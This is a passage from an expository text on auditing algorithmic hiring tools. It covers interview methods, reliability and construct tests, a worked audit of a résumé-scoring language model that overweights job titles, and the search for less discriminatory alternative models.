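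Interviewees also give the answers they think they should. Three of the recruiters withheld details because of company policy, and others may have described the approved procedure instead of what they actually did. Surati and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking participants to recount how they made their most recent hire. Specific questions can reveal contradictions. One director said his interview tool produced only a transcript, then explained how he asked it to pull out everything a candidate had said about pay. An auditor interviewing a vendor has the same problem, because developers may repeat the sales material that the interview was meant to check.

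Agreement among researchers doesn't guarantee that they have understood an interview correctly. Surati and colleagues labelled the transcripts independently and report an agreement of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. This agreement is a form of reliability and has the same limits as a test's reliability. Two researchers can agree on the label "deference" for a recruiter who has good reasons to trust her software.

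Finally, interviews are better for discovering a practice than for estimating how common it is. Suppose 10% of recruiters never check whom their software rejects. If a researcher picks 22 recruiters at random and they all answer honestly, the chance that at least one reveals the habit is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

That is a good chance of discovering it. But if none of the 22 mentions the habit, as many as 13% of all recruiters could still have it. Interviewees aren't a random sample and aren't always frank, so the true uncertainty is greater.

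Spending longer at one company doesn't solve this problem. If 10% of employers change their cut-offs during the hiring season, a researcher who picks one employer at random has a 10% chance of picking one that does, however long she stays. The shifting cut-offs at MultiCo are a good reason to ask every employer how it sets its own, but they don't show how many other employers change theirs.

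## Combining qualitative and technical methods in one audit

An auditor can use interviews and documents to decide what to measure, then use the measurements to decide what to ask next. The best-documented example in hiring is the audit of the personality tools Humantic AI and Crystal. Combining the methods takes longer than comparing selection rates, but it can reveal why a tool favours one group and whether another tool would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap between groups.

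### From an assumption to a test

Sloane and colleagues reasoned that if personality is stable, as the vendors assumed, a person's scores should stay the same when the situation or the type of file changes. Rhea and colleagues turned this reasoning into the three claims they tested, each of which corresponds to a kind of reliability that psychologists already measured.

| Claim | Kind of reliability |
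|---|---|
| File type doesn't affect the score | Parallel forms |
| The source doesn't affect the score | Cross-situational consistency |
| A score lasts | Test-retest |

Neither product met all three. The auditors used the theory of stable personality to decide where to look, but they took the claims they tested from what the vendors sold. Sloane and colleagues note that psychologists increasingly dispute the theory. The file-format result holds even if personality changes over the years, because saving a résumé as a PDF does not change the applicant's personality.

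The two projects overlapped, since Sloane worked on both and the matrix paper already cites the audit as unpublished work. The case is good evidence that one group of researchers could turn an assumption into a test, but weaker evidence that a different team would design an equally good test from a completed matrix.

Sloane and colleagues also want auditors to relate the results to the assumption being tested. For example, an auditor who finds that résumé and LinkedIn scores disagree could ask recruiters how often they put both kinds of score on one list. If they never do, the disagreement can't distort their rankings, but if they do it every day, the auditor should report the disagreement before other findings.

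### The order of a combined audit

A full audit could go through eight steps:

1. Record the claims. The auditor writes down what the vendor promises and what recruiters say they do with the score, and notes any differences.
2. Analyse the job. By watching employees and interviewing them and their managers, the auditor finds out which tasks matter and what a new employee must be able to do on arrival.
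3. Name the construct. The vendor and employer define the quality in plain words and explain what in an application reveals it.
4. Test reliability, by scoring the same applications twice and by changing details that shouldn't matter.
5. Test the construct and the prediction. The auditor checks whether the score follows the named quality, and compares it with job performance if the employer has records.
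6. Test adverse impact for each position, at the cut-off recruiters actually use.
7. Observe use. The auditor watches recruiters at work and checks the software's logs against what they said in the interviews.
8. Revise the tool, or the way the employer uses it, and repeat every test that the change could affect.

Testing similar jobs as a group can miss adverse impact in individual positions. In the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, the impact ratio for Black applicants across all computer and mathematical positions was 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, but one in six of those positions had adverse impact against Black applicants.

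### Whether to test the construct first

Under American law, an employer has to defend a hiring tool's validity only after someone has shown that it selects groups at different rates. The eight steps check validity first, because an employer should drop a tool that measures nothing useful even if it selects groups at equal rates.

Starting with a cheap test can also save money. Suppose a test with altered inputs costs $5,000 and one tool in four fails it, while a study of job performance costs $80,000 and half of all tools fail. If failing one test doesn't make failing the other more likely, an auditor who stops at the first failure can expect to spend

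altered inputs first: 5,000 + 0.75 × 80,000 = $65,000

job performance first: 80,000 + 0.5 × 5,000 = $82,500

Checking adverse impact early also makes practical sense. The employer may already have the selection rates in its database, whereas a performance study can take a year, and the tool keeps rejecting people in the meantime.

An employer can stop using a tool that has failed a validity test without testing it for bias. But it still needs a bias test to learn whom the tool rejected, because if the rejections fell mainly on one group, the employer may be liable for them and will have no evidence of validity to offer in its defence.

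A sensible auditor would therefore run the altered-input tests and the selection-rate comparison together in the first few weeks, then start the performance study if the tool is reliable. The study should go ahead even if the auditor finds no gap between groups.

### A worked audit: hiring support supervisors

Suppose a company with call centres in four cities hires supervisors for its support teams. A language model scores each résumé from 0 to 100, based partly on "leadership". On its website, the vendor describes the score as a guide for recruiters.

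The auditor interviews eight recruiters, and all eight say they reject everyone scoring below 70. The software's log supports their account, since recruiters opened 31 of the 1,254 résumés that scored below 70 last year. The auditor therefore tests for adverse impact at a cutoff of 70 instead of at the median score, which New York's rules would use.

Supervisors spend most of their time coaching agents, taking over difficult calls and planning shifts. Leadership in this job should therefore mean having coached people and been responsible for their work. But the vendor's developers say the model infers leadership mainly from job titles such as "team lead". Companies give different titles to people who do the same work, so the auditor decides to test how much the title affects the model's assessment of leadership.

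To test reliability, the auditor takes 200 résumés from people who were "senior support agents" and scores each one twice. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.96, and a résumé's two scores typically differ by about three points.

In the construct test, the auditor then changes the job title to "support team lead" and leaves the listed duties unchanged. Scores rise by 12 points on average, far more than they vary when the same résumé is scored again. When the auditor restores the original title and deletes the coaching duties instead, scores fall by only two points. Someone who coached ten people as a senior agent might therefore score 62 and never reach a recruiter, when the same duties under the title "support team lead" would score 74.

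Castleman and colleagues found a milder weakness of this kind in real models. The models chose the stronger résumé 85% of the time when the difference was an educational credential, and 81% of the time when it was a soft skill such as curiosity.

The auditor tests whether the résumé scores predict performance among the 120 supervisors whom the company hired before it bought the software. The scores have a correlation of 0.08 with the share of their teams' calls that needed no follow-up (plausible range −0.10 to 0.26). When the auditor removes the titles, the correlation rises to 0.19 (plausible range 0.01 to 0.36). The increase is encouraging, but 120 people are too few to establish that removing the titles improved the screener.

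**Adverse impact.** The auditor compares the men and women who scored at least 70.

| Office | Women who pass | Men who pass | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 111 of 300 (37%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.74 | 3.2 |
| Other three offices | 435 of 900 (48%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| All four | 546 of 1,200 (45.5%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 0.91 | 2.2 |

The company as a whole passes the four-fifths rule, but Phoenix fails it. The auditor goes back to the Phoenix recruiters and learns that the city's largest call centre gives its coaches the title "senior agent", and that many of the women who apply come from there. Without titles, 138 women and 147 men in Phoenix score at least 70, a ratio of 0.94. Chance could easily explain the remaining gap.

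The auditor concludes that the score is consistent but that its "leadership" measure mostly reflects job title. Relying on job title disadvantages women in Phoenix, and recruiters use the score to reject candidates automatically, though it is supposed to be only a guide.

The company should remove titles before scoring in all four offices, because a man in another city can lose an interview the same way. It should ask applicants directly how many people they have coached. Recruiters should stop rejecting résumés unread, and should reopen those that scored from 58 to 69, where a different title could have changed the outcome. The auditor then repeats the title test and recalculates the ratio for each office. Nobody yet knows whether the revised screener picks good supervisors, or how it treats older or disabled applicants.

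Interviews alone would have shown the auditor that titles counted, but not that a title counted six times as much as the coaching itself. If the audit had measured only selection rates, the company might have lowered the cut-off in Phoenix without fixing the fault anywhere.

### What to do with mixed results

Most audits will find some strengths and some faults. The employer's decision depends on the combination.

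| Reliable? | Evidence about the named quality and job performance | Adverse impact? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None needed yet | Yes or no | Stop using the score and check whom it rejected |
| Yes | Tested and weak | No | Stop; the tool is little better than a lottery |
| Yes | Tested and weak | Yes | Stop and reconsider the rejected applicants |
| Yes | Predicts performance, but not through the named quality | No | Keep it for the job tested, drop the name and find out what it measures |
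| Yes | Strong | No | Keep it and retest after any change |
| Yes | Strong | Yes | Search for an alternative; keep the tool only if a reasonable search fails |
| Yes | Never tested | Yes or no | Allow no automatic rejections until someone tests it |

A valid test with adverse impact is the hardest case. An employer that drops the test may hire less capable workers, but one that keeps it without looking further may be turning away members of one group unnecessarily.

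Castleman and colleagues describe validity and fairness as "analytically separable", but later urge researchers to treat them as "coupled objectives", because correcting for bias can make a model's choices less valid. Both points are sound, so an auditor should measure validity and fairness separately, and measure both again after changing either.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

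Two equally accurate models can treat groups very differently, because they can make their mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, 50 of each would do the job well, and two models each make 40 mistakes.

| | Mistakes | Women who pass | Men who pass | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Rejects 20 good women, passes 20 weak men | 30 | 70 | 80% | 0.43 |
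| Model B | Rejects 10 good applicants and passes 10 weak ones in each group | 50 | 50 | 80% | 1.00 |

Models built for the same task can often be equally accurate yet select different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that developers can therefore almost always find a model with less adverse impact and equal accuracy. Developers can search for one by building many versions with different inputs and settings, then comparing selection rates as well as accuracy. They already build many versions to improve accuracy, so the added comparison often takes little extra work.

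The reduction may be small, however. If 50 men and 50 women were qualified, a model that made only four mistakes could reject two qualified women and pass two unqualified men. Its ratio would be 48/52, or 0.92, with little left to improve. And if 50 men but only 30 women were qualified, even a perfect model would have a ratio of 0.6.

The best real example comes from lending, where Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then searched for alternative models by trying every possible subset of the model's inputs and adjusting its settings. It found several that it counted as equally good because their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of the original's. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's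 approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy.

The work took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. An auditor should therefore get the employer to agree on what counts as an equally good alternative before the search for one begins. An applicant would find it harder to win a similar dispute over a hiring tool if courts adopted the Justice Department's 2026 reading of Title VII, which favors the employer whenever an alternative's effectiveness is open to reasonable debate.

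Black and colleagues want the company that builds or uses a model to search for alternatives, instead of waiting for a rejected applicant to find one. This has some precedent. The Uniform Guidelines treat a reasonable search for alternatives as part of a validity study, and in 2006 a federal appeals court held that an employer had to show that other measures could not produce the same result. The proposal is convincing because the company has the data and developers that an applicant usually lacks.

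Critics object that such a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. The company stops training models when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ *c* / *b*

Here *c* is the cost of training a model and *b* is the value the company puts on reducing the gap by one unit. If a model costs $200 and each percentage point is worth $10,000, the company stops when it expects the next model to reduce the gap by no more than 0.02 points. Nobody knows the expected reduction, so the researchers' algorithm calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. In their tests on credit and housing data, each new model gained only hundredths of a percent after about 60 models.

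That answers the fear of an endless search well, but it lets the company choose *b*. An employer that puts a low value on equality could stop almost immediately and still follow the rule. An auditor should ask for *b* as well as the number of models.

A long search can also find a model that only appears to be an improvement. Suppose 60 models have the same true gap, and the auditor measures each on a separate sample with a typical error of two percentage points. The one with the smallest measured gap will look about 4.6 points better than it is. The developer should therefore test the chosen model on new data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test for this problem, which starts from the hypothesis that no better alternative exists and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

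Searching among models also can't fix a badly chosen target. If every model predicts biased supervisor ratings, equally accurate models are equally good at reproducing the bias. Black and colleagues describe how researchers reduced disparities in tax enforcement by changing the target from whether a tax return was fraudulent to how much money an audit would recover. An employer could similarly replace ratings with calls resolved, but it would need the job analysis to know whether that was a better measure of the work.

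### Prediction and diversity

An employer can also reduce adverse impact by choosing different tests or changing how much each one counts. Two formulas give the result of combining two tests with equal weight:

combined correlation with performance = (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2 + 2*c*)

combined gap between groups = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / √(2 + 2*c*)

*r* is each test's correlation with performance, *d* is the score gap between White and Black applicants in standard deviations, and *c* is the correlation between the two tests. The table uses the averages that Sackett and colleagues collected and assumes *c* is 0.2. The last two columns give the impact ratio for Black applicants when half or a fifth of White applicants pass the cut-off.

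| Method | Correlation with performance | Gap | Ratio, half pass | Ratio, a fifth pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Ability test | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Interview and ability test | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Interview and conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Ability test and conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

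Adding an ability test to the interview raises the correlation with job performance by 0.05 and cuts the impact ratio from 0.82 to 0.51. An employer that hired the top-scoring fifth of applicants would gain about 0.07 standard deviations in average performance. For many jobs, that gain would be too small to justify the lower impact ratio.

Employers and test providers often add a personality test to an ability test to reduce adverse impact, but *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* warns that this doesn't always work. In the table, adding the personality test raises the ability test's adverse impact ratio from 0.43 to only 0.64.

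Sackett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ability tests when they combined six selection methods. With the old validity figures, the ability test's best weight was the largest of the six, at 0.40. With the revised figures it is 0.23, behind structured interviews, integrity tests and questionnaires about an applicant's past. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, conclude that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. The conflict between the two goals is therefore smaller than psychologists used to think, but the paper finds that employers still have to give up some validity to reach an impact ratio of 0.80. All these figures are averages across many jobs, and an employer's own may differ a good deal.

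Some vendors try to reduce group differences inside the algorithm. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) reports two approaches that did this while maintaining validity. All five authors worked at HireVue, which has an interest in that result.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*. They prove that when an algorithm has to change its predictions to satisfy a limit on adverse impact, applicants from different groups with equal scores will almost always differ in expected performance. The change can also hurt some members of the disadvantaged group. Suppose the algorithm can't use race but learns that a certain postcode is more common among Black applicants and adds points for it. A highly qualified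 Black applicant from another postcode gets no extra points and may lose her place to someone less qualified.

This proof is compatible with the claim that better alternatives almost always exist, because the two arguments concern different situations. The proof assumes an ideal algorithm with plentiful data, which has no avoidable mistakes to redistribute. Real hiring models make many mistakes, so a developer can reasonably start by looking for a model that spreads them more evenly across groups. If the developer goes further and forces the selection rates closer together, it should check for differential prediction. In a separate study in the same paper, balancing the training data between races only slightly reduced group differences and slightly lowered accuracy.

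### Objections to combined audits

A serious objection to the performance study is that it requires a lot of time and data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, an employer needs scores and performance records for about 194 people. A company that hires 20 supervisors a year would need almost ten years to collect them. A vendor with many clients could run the study across several employers with similar jobs. The other steps require much less time and data. The company in the worked example could have found the problem with titles in a few weeks, using old résumés and its existing subscription.

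Outsiders can test a hiring algorithm's reliability and alter its inputs, but they can't watch recruiters or calculate selection rates without the employer's help. An employer that commissions the audit can provide that help, and its contract can require the vendor to cooperate.

A rejected applicant has no such power, but a new method may eventually help. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate whether a better alternative exists without building one. The applicant's expert trains as few as seven small models and uses them to plot a curve of the best available combinations of accuracy and equality. A formula extends the curve to models as large as the disputed one. If the employer's model falls well short of the curve, a better alternative probably exists. The expert still needs test data, a small sample of the training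 data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. The researchers have tried the formula only on synthetic data so far, so a court would have good reason to be cautious.

A third objection is that there is no agreed threshold for when a construct fails. Reliability has a textbook minimum of 0.90, but no similar figure exists for how closely a "leadership" score must follow leadership. An auditor can address this by choosing the pass mark before seeing any scores, as Rhea and colleagues' procedure requires, and by comparing the named quality with a rival explanation. In the worked example, the title moved the score by 12 points and the coaching duties moved it by two. That difference is large enough to show that the label is wrong without an official threshold, but closer cases will still require judgment.

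Regulators also need measures that two auditors would calculate in the same way, and two interviewers may hear different things. But once an interview has led to a test, a second auditor could repeat the test without speaking to a recruiter, by changing the same titles on the same résumés. Regulators can also standardize part of the fieldwork, as the British data protection regulator did when it asked every recruitment vendor it audited the same questions.

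Recent rules and audits cover parts of the sequence. The EU AI Act combines technical documentation with checks on bias and accuracy, but lets the developer choose the target. The 2026 study by Castleman and colleagues measures validity and fairness on the same set of résumés, without interviews or observation. An auditor can easily repeat its method by generating new résumés from an employer's current job descriptions, so the model can't have seen the test during training. New York's Local Law 144 requires auditors only to compare selection rates, although the paper suggests that it requires them to measure both validity and fairness.
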